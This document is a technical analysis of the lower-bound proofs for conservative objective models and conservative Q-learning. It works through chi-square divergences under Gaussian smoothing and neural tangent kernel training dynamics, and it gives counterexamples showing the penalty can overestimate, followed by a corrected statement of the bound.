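A dataset is a finite list of points, and an ascent that moves at all will almost always end at a point not on the list. If we use the list in place of D̄, the prediction at that end point appears in the objective only through the term α·E_μ[f̂]. The point has no label, so no other term limits how low the prediction can go. Lowering it from −10 to −1,000 improves the objective, and lowering it further always improves the objective more, so no minimizer exists. Predictions at recorded designs that are not themselves ascent points do have a finite optimum, which is exactly yᵢ + α.

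At the ascent point, μ is positive and the data density is zero, so the density ratio r is infinite. By the usual definition, which *Score the Algebra, Not the Span* (2026) also uses, the chi-square divergence is infinite whenever the first distribution gives positive probability to a region where the second gives none. A real network's predictions stay finite because neighboring predictions move together and training ends after a limited number of steps, but the formula for f̂* does not indicate what values they reach.

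Smoothing replaces each recorded input xᵢ with a spherical Gaussian distribution centered at xᵢ, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and D̄ is the average of these N distributions. Its density is positive everywhere, so every input now has some weight in the regression error. Pushing a prediction below its label therefore incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between them.

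The ascent points need noise too. If μ consists of exact end points, each has positive probability under μ but zero probability under D̄, because a continuous distribution gives no probability to single points. Trabucco and colleagues assume that, for each starting design, the distribution of end points is positive at every input, and they suggest adding random noise during the ascent to ensure this. The derivation instead needs μ to have a density and D̄ to be positive wherever μ is. It doesn't matter if μ is zero at some inputs, because f̂* is simply y + α there.

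Beckham and Pal point out that the ascent in the published method adds no noise, and that without noise the end points collect at the peaks of the surrogate. They propose Langevin sampling, which adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step. Even then, a density that is positive everywhere does not guarantee a finite divergence, because the divergence also depends on the widths of the two distributions.

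### How the noise width determines the divergence

Take a single recorded design, and let the ascent move it by a distance Δ. If D̄ and μ are Gaussian with the same width σ, one centered at the recorded design and the other at the end of the ascent, then

χ² = exp(Δ²/σ²) − 1.

Let z be the position along the ascent direction, measured from the recorded design. Dividing the two Gaussian densities gives r = exp((Δz − Δ²/2)/σ²). Over the ascent points, z has mean Δ and standard deviation σ, so ln r is normal with mean Δ²/(2σ²) and standard deviation Δ/σ. The average of r is therefore exp(Δ²/σ²). When Δ = σ, subtracting 1 from this average gives about 1.718. *On power chi expansions of f-divergences* (2019) reports the same value numerically.

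The same distribution of r shows how f̂* compares with the label at individual ascent points. The third column below gives how far f̂* is below the label at the median ascent point, and the last column gives the share of ascent points where f̂* is above the label.

| Distance moved | χ² (average reduction ÷ α) | Reduction at the median point ÷ α | Share above the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 width | 1.7 | 0.65 | 31% |
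| 2 widths | 53.6 | 6.4 | 16% |
| 3 widths | 8,102 | 89 | 7% |

At a distance of three widths, the average reduction is about ninety times the median. Most of that average comes from a small share of ascent points that lie far out on the side away from the data. As the distance grows, the lower bound holds in expectation by a very large margin, but much of that margin comes from points that a search would rarely reach.

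With many recorded designs, an ascent from one may end near another, where D̄ is high, and r is then moderate. The chi-square divergence between two mixtures is at most the average divergence between their paired components, so the average of exp(Δ²/σ²) − 1 over the ascents is an upper bound on the divergence for the whole dataset. The bound is nearly exact when the recorded designs are far apart relative to σ.

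In many dimensions, the divergence is huge unless the noise is very wide. In the earlier example of a robot body with sixty coordinates, the ascent moved each coordinate by 0.25, a total distance of 1.94. Noise with σ = 0.25 would typically move a recorded design about as far, since 0.25 × √60 is also 1.94. But the two distributions hardly overlap, because the noise scatters designs in all directions while the ascent moves them in one. The divergence is exp(60) − 1, or about 10²⁶. Reducing it to 1.7 requires σ = 1.94, which makes a typical noise vector 15 long, almost eight times the length of the ascent. Trabucco and colleagues rescale each input coordinate to a standard deviation of 1, so on that scale such noise would be about twice as wide as the data.

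No trained network would underestimate the objective by 10²⁶·α. If the noise is at all narrow, the exact minimizer is a function that no real network comes close to, so a proof about networks has to follow how each training step changes the parameters.

The widths of μ and D̄ need not match. A lemma in *Floodgate* (2020), a paper on measuring the importance of variables, covers Gaussians with different covariances. If both have the same center, and μ has variance s² in each of d coordinates against σ² for D̄, the formula reduces to

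χ² = (σ² / (s·√(2σ² − s²)))^d − 1.

With s² = 1.5σ², the divergence is 0.15 in one dimension and about 5,600 in sixty, even though the ascent has not moved the center. The values are the same with s² = 0.5σ², so bunching the ascent points together also raises the divergence. As s approaches zero, which is the case of an ascent without noise, μ collapses to a single point and the divergence grows without limit. The growth with dimension comes from the exponent d. *On Relations Between the Relative entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications* (2020) notes that ln(1 + χ²) is the Rényi divergence of order 2, a standard measure of distance between distributions, and this quantity adds up over independent coordinates.

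The divergence is infinite when s² reaches 2σ². At order 2, the general Gaussian formula in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) likewise requires the variance of μ to be less than twice that of D̄. The divergence is the integral of μ²/D̄, minus one. If μ is too wide, μ² falls off no faster than D̄ in the tails, so distant inputs make the integral infinite. The density ratio is finite at every input, but its average over the ascent points is infinite, and the objective again has no finite minimum.

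This limits how much noise the ascent can include. If the starting points already have the smoothed variance σ² and the surrogate is nearly flat, fifty steps that each add noise of standard deviation ε bring the total variance to σ² + 50ε². That exceeds 2σ² once ε is greater than 0.14σ. Trabucco and colleagues suggest adding noise to make μ positive everywhere, but noise that is slightly too strong can make the divergence infinite.

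The appendix proof also smooths the data twice. It draws a starting point from the smoothed density and then draws the regression input from a Gaussian around that point, so the total variance around a recorded design is 2σ². If μ has the same doubled variance, a move of 3σ gives a divergence of exp(4.5) − 1, or about 89, instead of 8,102. The argument still holds, but putting numbers into it requires a clear definition of σ.

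### Labels that nobody measured

The regression error requires a label at every input that D̄ can produce, and nearly all of these inputs are noisy copies of recorded designs. In their proof, Trabucco and colleagues treat y(x) as a known function that is also defined at the noisy inputs. If the labels are the true values, the conclusion E_μ[f̂*] = E_μ[f] − αχ² is correct, but nobody can compute the training objective because the dataset contains only the values at the original inputs.

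A practical substitute is to give each noisy copy the label of the design it came from. Regression then aims at a weighted average of the recorded labels,

ȳ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x)·yᵢ,

where wᵢ(x) is the probability that a noisy input found at x started from xᵢ. The exact minimizer becomes ȳ(x) − α(r(x) − 1), and its average over the ascent points is

E_μ[f̂*] = E_μ[f] + E_μ[ȳ − f] − αχ².

The middle term is the label error. When it is positive, α must be at least the label error divided by χ². In the two-cell example, where αχ² is 2.72, the label in cell B could be up to 3.4 too high before the average over the ascent points rose above the truth.

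Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a root-mean-square length of σ√d. If the true objective has Lipschitz constant L and the original measurements are exact, reused labels are therefore wrong by at most Lσ√d on average over the smoothed data. *Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Lin, Zheng and Jordan, 2022) cites the same limit for how much averaging a function over Gaussian noise changes its value. The average error nearly reaches this limit when the objective falls with slope L in every direction from a recorded peak. In sixty dimensions, the error is then 7.71Lσ, against a limit of 7.75Lσ.

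The error can go in either direction, but overestimates seem likely because noise moves designs off the thin set of valid ones. In the earlier example with f(x) = x₁ − x₂² and all data at x₂ = 0, noise lowers the true value by σ² on average, while the reused label stays the same. If fifty-nine coordinates behaved like x₂, the labels would be 59σ² too high on average.

The error can be even larger at the ascent points, because they are farther from the recorded designs. With one recorded design, an ascent of length Δ and noise of width σ, the error can be as large as L·√(Δ² + dσ²). The table applies this formula to the sixty-coordinate example with Δ = 1.94. The smallest safe α makes αχ² equal to the largest possible label error, and the last column shows how much that α lowers the prediction at the median ascent point.

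| Noise width σ | Largest label error | χ² | Smallest safe α | Reduction at the median point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.94 | 15.1L | 1.7 | 8.8L | 5.7L |
| 0.97 | 7.7L | 53.6 | 0.14L | 0.92L |
| 0.65 | 5.4L | 8,102 | 0.0007L | 0.06L |

With narrower noise, the labels are more accurate and a tiny α is enough, but the penalty at the median ascent point (last column) shrinks much faster than the label error. In the bottom row, the labels may be too high by 5.4L, while the penalty lowers the surrogate's value at the median ascent point by only 0.06L. The average is still a valid lower bound because a few ascent points have enormous density ratios, but the surrogate may overestimate the true value at most of the others. Preventing overestimation at the median point as well would take an α of 0.06L, about ninety times larger.

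Bounded noise avoids the factor √d. Lin and colleagues note that averaging an L-Lipschitz function over a ball of radius δ changes it by at most Lδ, whatever the dimension. However, D̄ is then zero outside the balls around the recorded designs, so the density ratio is again infinite at any ascent point outside them. Larger balls can contain the ascent points, but the ratio is still extreme. If the noise around each recorded design fills a ball of radius 2Δ, and the noise around the end of the ascent fills a ball of radius Δ inside it, r is 2^d throughout the smaller ball, which is about 10¹⁸ in sixty dimensions.

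## One training step under the neural tangent kernel

The exact minimizer f̂* sets the prediction at each input separately. A network can't do this, because all its predictions depend on the same parameters θ. A training step that lowers the prediction at one input also moves the predictions at others. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) says by how much. For two inputs x and x′ it is

G(x, x′) = ∇θf̂(x) · ∇θf̂(x′),

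where ∇θf̂(x) lists the slopes of the prediction at x with respect to each parameter, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

To lower the prediction at x′, gradient descent changes the parameters by −η∇θf̂(x′). From here on, η is the learning rate for the parameters, not the step size of the ascent on inputs. For small η, this update changes the prediction at x by about −ηG(x, x′), so the prediction at x also falls if G(x, x′) is positive and rises if it is negative.

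For a line f̂(x) = wx + b with parameters w and b, the gradient is ∇θf̂(x) = (x, 1), so the kernel is G(x, x′) = xx′ + 1. If w and b start at 0 and the only training design is x′ = 2 with label 1, a regression step with η = 0.1 moves w to 0.2 and b to 0.1. The prediction rises by 0.5 at x = 2, where the kernel is 5, and by 0.7 at x = 3, where the kernel is 7. At x = −1 the kernel is −1, and the prediction falls by 0.1.

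The line's kernel contains neither w nor b, so training never changes it. The network f̂(x) = uvx, with one hidden unit and no nonlinearity, has parameter gradient (vx, ux) and kernel (u² + v²)xx′, which generally changes as u and v change. Practical networks resemble this second model, and *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) notes that their kernels change during training.

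### Why a fixed kernel makes a network linear

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel and proved two results about networks whose hidden layers become infinitely wide, one layer after another. The kernel is random at the start of training because the network's parameters are random. Theorem 1 shows that this randomness disappears as width grows, and the kernel approaches a function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial parameters. Theorem 2 shows that, in this infinite-width limit, called the NTK regime, the kernel stays constant for any finite training time, as long as the total correction that the loss applies stays bounded. Squared-error regression meets this condition because its errors shrink. In the paper's experiments, the kernel of a network of depth four grew visibly within 200 steps at width 500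 and hardly changed at width 10,000.

A fixed kernel is a strong condition. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, prove that the kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its parameters:

f̂_θ(x) = f̂_θ₀(x) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇θf̂_θ₀(x),

where θ₀ is the starting point of training. The prediction can still be a complicated function of the input x. But training now only chooses the coefficients of a fixed set of functions, the entries of ∇θf̂_θ₀(x), as in ordinary linear regression.

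Liu and colleagues also explain why width produces this linearity. In a network with one hidden layer of m units and an output scaled by 1/√m, each weight moves by roughly 1/√m during training. With 10,000 units that is 0.01 per weight, but the weights together move a distance of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. The gradient also has a length of about 1, so this movement can change the prediction by about 1. The curvature is only about 1/√m = 0.01, so it changes the prediction by at most ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005. The weights therefore move far enough to fit the data while the network stays almost exactly linear in them. This argument can fail even for very wide networks, for example if the output passes through a nonlinearity or one of the hidden layers is narrow.

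Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) show in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the difference between a network of width n and its linear version stays at most of order 1/√n throughout training, so a hundredfold increase in width cuts the bound by a factor of ten. Their theorem assumes squared error on a fixed, finite dataset, a learning rate below a threshold, and a limiting kernel whose smallest eigenvalue on the data is positive.

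Conservative training doesn't meet the conditions of either theorem. Jacot and colleagues allow very general training signals, including those from a second network, but only at a fixed, finite set of inputs. Ascent points move whenever the surrogate changes, and the smoothed density covers infinitely many inputs. The NTK regime is therefore an extra assumption for conservative training. The two theorems make it plausible for wide networks but don't prove it.

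### Proposition 1 and its assumptions

The lower-bound theorem for conservative objective models is Proposition 1 in Trabucco and colleagues' main text, and Theorem 2 of their appendix is the formal version. It assumes the following:

- The true objective f is L-Lipschitz and the surrogate f̂ is L̂-Lipschitz, with L̂ much larger than L.
- The end points of the ascent from each starting design have positive density at every input, which noise during the ascent would ensure.
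- The data follow the smoothed density D̄, and the label y(x) is a known function of the input.
- Training is gradient descent on the conservative objective with a small learning rate, in the NTK regime.
- The kernel is positive semidefinite at every step (an assumption that appears only in the appendix).
- The penalty weight α is "sufficiently large".

The theorem has two parts. Let f̂ᵏ be the surrogate after k training steps and Gᵏ its kernel. The first part states that for every recorded design x₀ and every input x,

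f̂ᵏ⁺¹(x) = max{ f̂ᵏ⁺¹(x₀) − L̂‖x − x₀‖, f̃ᵏ⁺¹(x) − ηα(E_μ[Gᵏ(x, x′)] − E_D̄[Gᵏ(x, x′)]) },

where both averages are over x′. The first entry in the maximum is a floor that the Lipschitz constant L̂ puts under the prediction. The second part states that as the number of steps goes to infinity, the surrogate satisfies

E_μ[f̂] ≤ E_μ[f],

which is the expected lower bound.

In the proof, f̃ᵏ⁺¹ comes from a single regression step starting at f̂ᵏ, which already includes the effects of k penalized steps. The theorem describes f̃ᵏ⁺¹ as the result "if conservative training were not used", so readers could easily mistake it for f̂₀.

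Two of the assumptions differ greatly in strength. Positive semidefiniteness costs nothing, because every neural tangent kernel has it. For any inputs xᵢ and any numbers cᵢ,

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼG(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ‖Σᵢ cᵢ∇θf̂(xᵢ)‖² ≥ 0.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about α, but the theorem gives no formula for α. Kumar and colleagues give one in their version for linear models (Theorem D.1), where α may change from step to step. There, α must be at least the average overestimate of the unpenalized fit divided by the average reduction the penalty produces per unit of α. If the unpenalized fit is 2 too high on average and each unit of α lowers the average by 0.5, then α must be at least 4. The formula works only if that reduction is positive.

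### Deriving the update

Trabucco and colleagues' derivation follows one that Kumar and colleagues had given for Q-functions (Theorem D.2). The gradient of the conservative objective with respect to the parameters is

α(E_μ[∇θf̂(x′)] − E_D̄[∇θf̂(x′)]) + E_D̄[(f̂(x′) − y(x′))∇θf̂(x′)].

The ascent points also depend on θ, but the derivation holds μ fixed while taking this gradient. A gradient descent step then subtracts η times the gradient from θᵏ to give θᵏ⁺¹.

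To find out what this does to the prediction at some input x, the proof uses a first-order expansion:

f̂ᵏ⁺¹(x) ≈ f̂ᵏ(x) + (θᵏ⁺¹ − θᵏ) · ∇θf̂ᵏ(x).

Substituting the parameter change turns every product of two gradients into a kernel value:

f̂ᵏ⁺¹(x) ≈ f̂ᵏ(x) + ηE_D̄[(y(x′) − f̂ᵏ(x′))Gᵏ(x, x′)] − ηα(E_μ[Gᵏ(x, x′)] − E_D̄[Gᵏ(x, x′)]).

The first two terms sum to f̃ᵏ⁺¹(x), the result of an ordinary regression step. This step moves the prediction at x by the kernel-weighted average of the errors on the data. If the surrogate is too low at designs that have a large positive kernel value with x, the prediction at x rises.

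The last term, the effect of the penalty, lowers the prediction at x if the average kernel value between x and the ascent points exceeds the average between x and the data, and raises it if the average with the data is larger. The labels and current predictions affect this term only through the kernel and the location of the ascent points. The penalty therefore shifts a prediction by the same amount whether it is already too low or too high.

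With the density ratio r = μ/D̄, the difference between the two kernel averages is E_D̄[(r(x′) − 1)Gᵏ(x, x′)], so the whole update becomes

f̂ᵏ⁺¹(x) ≈ f̂ᵏ(x) + ηE_D̄[(f̂*(x′) − f̂ᵏ(x′))Gᵏ(x, x′)].

This is a regression step toward the altered labels f̂* = y − α(r − 1). The kernel limits the network's movement toward the exact minimizer, so its predictions need not come close to the extremely low values that f̂* can take.

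For the line, suppose the data have mean 1, the ascent points have mean 3, η = 0.1 and α = 1. The kernel between x and the ascent points averages 3x + 1, and the kernel between x and the data averages x + 1. The penalty therefore changes the prediction at x by −0.1 × 2x = −0.2x. This lowers the average prediction by 0.6 over the ascent points and by 0.2 over the data, but raises the prediction at x = −1 by 0.2.

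### Kernel means and the shrinking gap

The kernel mean of a distribution is the average parameter gradient over its inputs:

m_μ = E_μ[∇θf̂(x)] and m_D̄ = E_D̄[∇θf̂(x)].

*Differentially Private Neural Tangent Kernels for Privacy-Preserving Data Generation* (2023) describes the parameter gradient as an explicit embedding for the kernel, so each input becomes a point in parameter space. A kernel mean is then the average of these points. For the line, the two means are (3, 1) and (1, 1).

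In this notation, the penalty changes the prediction at x by −ηα(m_μ − m_D̄) · ∇θf̂(x). Averaging over the ascent points replaces the last factor with m_μ, and averaging over the data replaces it with m_D̄. The two averages change by

−ηα(m_μ − m_D̄) · m_μ and −ηα(m_μ − m_D̄) · m_D̄.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the change in the gap E_μ[f̂] − E_D̄[f̂]:

−ηα‖m_μ − m_D̄‖².

A squared length is never negative, so to first order the penalty never widens the gap between the average predictions at ascent points and at data points. In the line example the squared length is 4, and the gap shrinks by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, the difference between the reductions of 0.6 and 0.2. This follows because the penalty is α times the gap, the gap's gradient is m_μ − m_D̄, and a small gradient-descent step on any quantity lowers it unless its gradient is zero.

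This result holds for any kernel, any labels and any α > 0, but it is weaker than the theorem's conclusion. The gap can shrink because the ascent-point average falls or because the data average rises, and the lower bound requires the ascent-point average to fall. The result also covers only the penalty's contribution to the step, and the regression part may widen the gap again. It applies only to the ascent points from the start of the step, which move once the surrogate changes.

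The squared length ‖m_μ − m_D̄‖² has a name in statistics, the squared maximum mean discrepancy. *Deep Active Learning by Leveraging Training Dynamics* (2021) computes it for the NTK directly from kernel values:

E[G(x₁, x₂)] + E[G(x₁′, x₂′)] − 2E[G(x₁, x₁′)],

where x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from one distribution and x₁′ and x₂′ from the other. Statisticians use such discrepancies to test whether two samples come from the same distribution, and *Training Guarantees of Neural Network Classification Two-Sample Tests by Kernel Analysis* (2024) discusses tests of this kind based on the NTK.

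For a single training step, this discrepancy plays the role that the chi-square divergence plays for the exact minimizer, but it can be zero even when the chi-square divergence is enormous. Suppose the data all lie close to 1 and have mean 1, while half of the ascent points lie at −9 and half at 11. The ascent points also have mean 1, so the line's kernel means coincide and the penalty has no effect. Adding a parameter c, so that f̂(x) = wx + b + cx², would let the penalty act on the difference in spread. In general, the penalty can act on a difference between the ascent points and the data only if that difference changes the network's average parameter gradient.

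The discrepancy also stays finite without smoothing, because the kernel mean of a finite list of designs or exact ascent end points is an average of finitely many gradients. The gap-shrinking result therefore holds for the raw dataset and a noiseless ascent, where the chi-square divergence is infinite.

### Which steps are exact

With μ held fixed, the parameter gradient and its split into a regression part and a penalty part are exact. The expansion of the prediction is exact only for models that are linear in their parameters, such as the line. For other models, its error is proportional to η², while the change in the prediction is proportional to η.

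The model f̂(x) = uvx shows how large the error can be. The parameters start at u = v = 1, the means are still 1 and 3 with α = 1, and the step applies only the penalty. With η = 0.1, the kernel formula predicts that the slope uv falls from 1 to 0.6. Both parameters actually fall to 0.8, so the slope falls to 0.64 and the gap shrinks by 0.72 instead of 0.8. With η = 0.01, the predicted change in slope is 0.04 and the actual change is 0.0396, an error of 1%. With η = 1.5, the step overshoots to u = v = −2, and the gap grows from 2 to 8. The guarantee that the gap never widens therefore requires a small learning rate.

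This analysis still holds if the kernel changes during training, because each step uses the current network's kernel. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization in Underparameterized Neural Networks*, work with gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small training steps. In this limit, the regression formula holds exactly at every moment with the network's current kernel. By the same chain rule, the penalty reduces the gap at a rate of exactly α‖m_μ − m_D̄‖².

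A fixed kernel matters when we compare whole training runs with and without the penalty. For the line, suppose the smoothed data have variance 4 and the ascent points are held fixed. The gap is smaller in the penalized run by 0.4 after one step, by 0.6 after two, and by 1 in the limit. The reductions don't add up because each regression step partly undoes the earlier penalties. We can calculate the difference between the runs without knowing the labels, which cancel because both runs have the same kernel. If the kernel depended on the parameters, the runs' kernels would differ after the first step and the labels would no longer cancel.

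A small learning rate doesn't keep the kernel fixed. In the model f̂(x) = uvx, one penalty step with η = 0.1 reduces the kernel from 2xx′ to 1.28xx′. Ten steps with η = 0.01 reduce it to about 1.34xx′, because the parameters change by almost the same amount in total. Only a different model, such as a much wider network, would make the kernel more stable.

For squared-error training, Bowman and Montúfar bound the effect of a kernel that changes during training. They split the errors on the data into patterns, the eigenvectors of the fixed kernel's matrix, which would shrink independently if the kernel stayed fixed. If the kernel matrix drifts by at most ε, the remaining error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ changes by at most ε/λ times the overall initial error. With a drift of 0.01, the error in a pattern with eigenvalue 0.1 changes by at most 10% of the initial error. A pattern with eigenvalue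 0.001 shrinks a hundred times more slowly, and its bound is ten times the initial error, which is too loose to show that the fixed-kernel calculation is accurate for that pattern.

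## Whether the penalty always lowers the predictions that matter

To first order, the penalty never widens the gap between the average prediction at the ascent points and the average over the data. The second half of Proposition 1's proof needs more than this. It needs the average over the ascent points to fall at every training step, compared with a step of regression alone. The penalty changes that average by −ηα·m_μ·(m_μ − m_D̄), so the proof requires

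m_μ · (m_μ − m_D̄) ≥ 0.

Trabucco and colleagues give two reasons for this inequality. The kernel is positive semidefinite, and the expression has the same form as one in Theorem D.1 of the paper on conservative Q-learning. The first reason is too weak because the expression is a product of two different vectors, not a squared length, so it can have either sign.

For the line f̂(x) = wx + b, suppose the data have mean 2 and the ascent points have mean 1.5. The kernel means are then m_D̄ = (2, 1) and m_μ = (1.5, 1), and the product m_μ · (m_μ − m_D̄) is 1.5 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0 = −0.75. The penalty therefore raises the average prediction over the ascent points by 0.75ηα and the average over the data by ηα, so the gap still shrinks, by 0.25ηα. The penalty can raise the average over the ascent points only if m_μ, their average parameter gradient, is shorter than m_D̄.

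The inequality therefore depends on Theorem D.1 and its extension to neural networks, Theorem D.2. The counterexamples and the corrected statement below are new calculations that appear in neither paper, and they are short enough to check by hand.

### Theorem D.1 and the missing constant

Kumar and colleagues prove Theorem D.1 for estimates that are linear in fixed features, Q̂(s,a) = w·F(s,a), where F(s,a) is a list of numbers describing a state and an action. They assume that the recorded data determine the weights w uniquely, and that the penalty uses the policy π under evaluation. Each round of training minimizes the conservative objective completely, for fixed regression targets. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

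Q̂ = P(target) − α·P(r − 1),

where r = π/π_β and P is a projection. It replaces any function with the closest one that the features can represent, measured by average squared distance over the data.

The first term, P(target), is the result of regression alone. The penalty therefore lowers the policy's estimated value, averaged over states, by α·E_π[P(r − 1)]. With a table of actions, P changes nothing and E_π[P(r − 1)] is the chi-square divergence. With features, the proof requires showing that this expectation is never negative.

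Kumar and colleagues look for the policy that makes this quantity smallest, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and conclude that the smallest value is 0. Their solution for the multiplier is correct only if the features can represent a constant function, one with the same value for every state and action. Completing the square shows what can happen otherwise. Write ‖g‖² for the average of g² over the data, and P1 for the closest the features can come to the constant 1. Then

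E_π[P(r − 1)] = ‖Pr − ½·P1‖² − ¼·‖P1‖².

If the features can represent constants, P1 = 1 and the right-hand side equals ‖Pr − 1‖², which is never negative. If they can't, the right-hand side can be as low as −¼·‖P1‖². Since ‖P1‖² is at most 1, the penalty could in that case raise the policy's estimated value by up to α/4.

In an example with one state and two actions, the actions have features 1 and 2, so Q̂ is w for the first action and 2w for the second. The data contain both actions equally often, and the policy always chooses the first. The average prediction is w under the policy and 1.5w in the data, so the penalty is α(w − 1.5w) = −0.5αw. Training lowers this penalty by raising w. If both actions have a true value of 0, the regression error is 1.25w², and the sum of the error and the penalty is smallest at w = 0.2α. The quantity that should be nonnegative is therefore −0.2, and the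 conservative estimate of the policy's value is 0.2α too high. The quantity is also negative for a policy that mixes the two actions but chooses the first more than half the time.

This example also contradicts Kumar and colleagues' remark, after the theorem, that any α > 0 is enough when the features can represent the true values exactly. In the example, w = 0 represents them exactly, yet every α > 0 produces an overestimate.

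The theorem's formula for α fails as well. It divides the overestimate from regression alone by E_π[P(r − 1)] and replaces a negative result with 0. If the true values are 0 and 1, regression alone gives w = 0.4, which overestimates the first action's value by 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by −0.2 gives −2, so the formula allows any α from 0 upward. The actual estimate is 0.4 + 0.2α, which is too high for every such α.

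Adding a constant feature fixes the example, because the two actions then have independent estimates and the quantity rises from −0.2 to 1. With several states, however, one shared constant guarantees the inequality only on average over states, which is weaker than the per-state inequality stated in the proof.

### Theorem D.2 and single training steps

Theorem D.2 extends the result to neural networks. Its proof replaces the features F with the network's parameter gradients, and complete minimization with one step of gradient descent. The expression that must be nonnegative is now the average under π of

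M·D·(r − 1),

where M is the matrix of kernel values and D is the diagonal matrix of data frequencies. Kumar and colleagues say that "a similar analysis" shows this. But M·D is not a projection, and the argument for D.1 depends on the properties of one. Written with kernel means, the expression is m_π·(m_π − m_β), where m_π and m_β are the average parameter gradients under the policy and the recorded behavior. This is the same product that Trabucco and colleagues need.

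A constant feature no longer determines the sign of the product. Most networks have an output bias, a parameter added to every prediction. The gradient of the prediction with respect to this bias is 1 at every input, so the bias contributes 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 to the product. The line in the first example has such a bias, and its product was still −0.75.

The two theorems differ because complete minimization adjusts the bias until the predictions match the labels on average over the data, which cancels any general upward drift. A single step doesn't include this correction, which can take many steps. Suppose the true objective is f(x) = −x, the data are at 1 and 3, and the ascent points are held fixed at 0.5 and 2.5. If the line starts at the exact fit, w = −1 and b = 0, and is trained with η = 0.1 and α = 1, its average prediction over the ascent points is too high for the first 25 steps, by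 up to 0.11. From step 26 it is too low, and it eventually settles 0.25 below the truth.

Some kernels guarantee the sign at every step. If the average kernel value between an input and the data is the same for all inputs, then m_μ·m_D̄ = ‖m_D̄‖², and the product reduces to ‖m_μ − m_D̄‖², which is never negative. For a line, centering the inputs so that the data have mean zero satisfies this condition. A network's parameter gradients are nonlinear functions of the input, so centering the inputs generally does not make the average kernel value constant.

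There appears to be no published correction of either proof. In the four public reviews of Kumar and colleagues' paper, no reviewer questioned the sign, but one found errors in the theorem statements and noted that the required α could be many times the largest possible value. Another objected that α depends on the policy, which keeps changing during training, and said after the authors replied that they had not answered this point. The meta-review recommended acceptance on the condition that the authors make significant changes and clarify the remaining points. Beckham and Pal's later analysis of conservative objective models does not examine the lower bound.

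### A counterexample to the lower bound

Proposition 1 draws a conclusion about the end of training, so a negative sign at one step does not by itself refute it, but the following example does. The true objective is f(x) = −x, the only recorded design is x = 2 with label −2, and the surrogate is f̂(x) = wx. The ascent takes one step of size 1, which moves it from 2 to 2 + w because the surrogate has slope w.

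Regression alone gives w = −1, and the surrogate equals the true objective everywhere. With the penalty, and with the ascent point held fixed while taking the gradient, as in the published method, the gradient with respect to w is

α·[(2 + w) − 2] + 2(2w + 2) = (4 + α)w + 4.

Gradient descent with a small learning rate settles where this is zero, at w = −4/(4 + α).

| α | Slope w | Ascent point | Prediction | True value | Overestimate |
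|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 1.2 | −0.96 | −1.2 | 0.24 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| 36 | −0.1 | 1.9 | −0.19 | −1.9 | 1.71 |

Every positive α produces an overestimate, which grows toward 2 as α increases. The unpenalized model was exact, so the penalty causes the entire error.

The example satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The kernel xx′ is positive semidefinite and never changes. The true objective has Lipschitz constant 1, and the surrogate's slope is below 1, so any L̂ above 1 is a valid limit for the surrogate. Smoothing the example makes little difference. If the data have mean 2 and variance σ², with true values as labels, and the ascent adds mean-zero noise, the 4 in the formula for w becomes 4 + σ². With σ = 1 and α = 4, the average overestimate falls from 0.75 to 0.64.

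The penalty fails here because it flattens the surrogate. One ascent step of size s moves an input by s·∇f̂(x) and raises its prediction by about s·‖∇f̂(x)‖². The gap between the ascent points and the data is therefore about s times the average squared slope of the surrogate. Since each update holds the ascent points fixed, it captures half the effect of the slope on this quantity, and for short ascents the whole method behaves like regression with the extra term

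½·αs·E_D̄[‖∇f̂(x)‖²].

In the example this is exactly ½αw². Flattening a surrogate lowers its predictions in some places and raises them in others. The line f̂(x) = wx always passes through the origin, so flattening it raises every prediction for positive x toward zero, while the true values are all negative.

### A corrected statement

The expected lower bound can be recovered under stronger conditions. Suppose that the surrogate is linear in its parameters, with fixed features that can represent constants. Suppose also that the ascent distribution μ is fixed and that training reaches the minimum of the conservative objective. Then

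E_μ[f̂] = E_μ[Py] − α·‖Pr − 1‖²,

where Py is the best fit without the penalty, r is the density ratio μ/D̄, and ‖·‖² averages the square over D̄.

The proof starts from the minimizer, f̂ = Py − α(Pr − 1), which has the same form as in Theorem D.1. For any function g that the model can represent, E_μ[g] = E_D̄[r·g] = E_D̄[Pr·g], because the part of r that the projection removes is uncorrelated with g. Taking g = 1 shows that Pr averages 1 over D̄. Taking g = Pr − 1 gives

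E_μ[Pr − 1] = E_D̄[Pr·(Pr − 1)] = E_D̄[(Pr − 1)²],

where the last step subtracts E_D̄[Pr − 1] = 0. Averaging the minimizer over μ then gives the result.

This works even for raw data and noiseless ascent points, where r is infinite, because the equation E_μ[g] = E_D̄[Pr·g] defines Pr using only averages of functions the model can represent. Those averages are finite.

Suppose the model is a line, f̂(x) = wx + b, with data at 1 and 3, f(x) = −x, one ascent step of size 1 and α = 1. Training converges to w = −0.5 and b = −1, so the ascent step moves the data points to 0.5 and 2.5. Here Pr = 1 − 0.5(x − 2), and ‖Pr − 1‖² = 0.25.

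| | Ascent point 0.5 | Ascent point 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | −1.25 | −2.25 | −1.75 |
| True value | −0.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

The average is too low by 0.25, which matches the formula. But the prediction at 2.5 is still 0.25 too high, so even the corrected statement gives no bound at individual designs.

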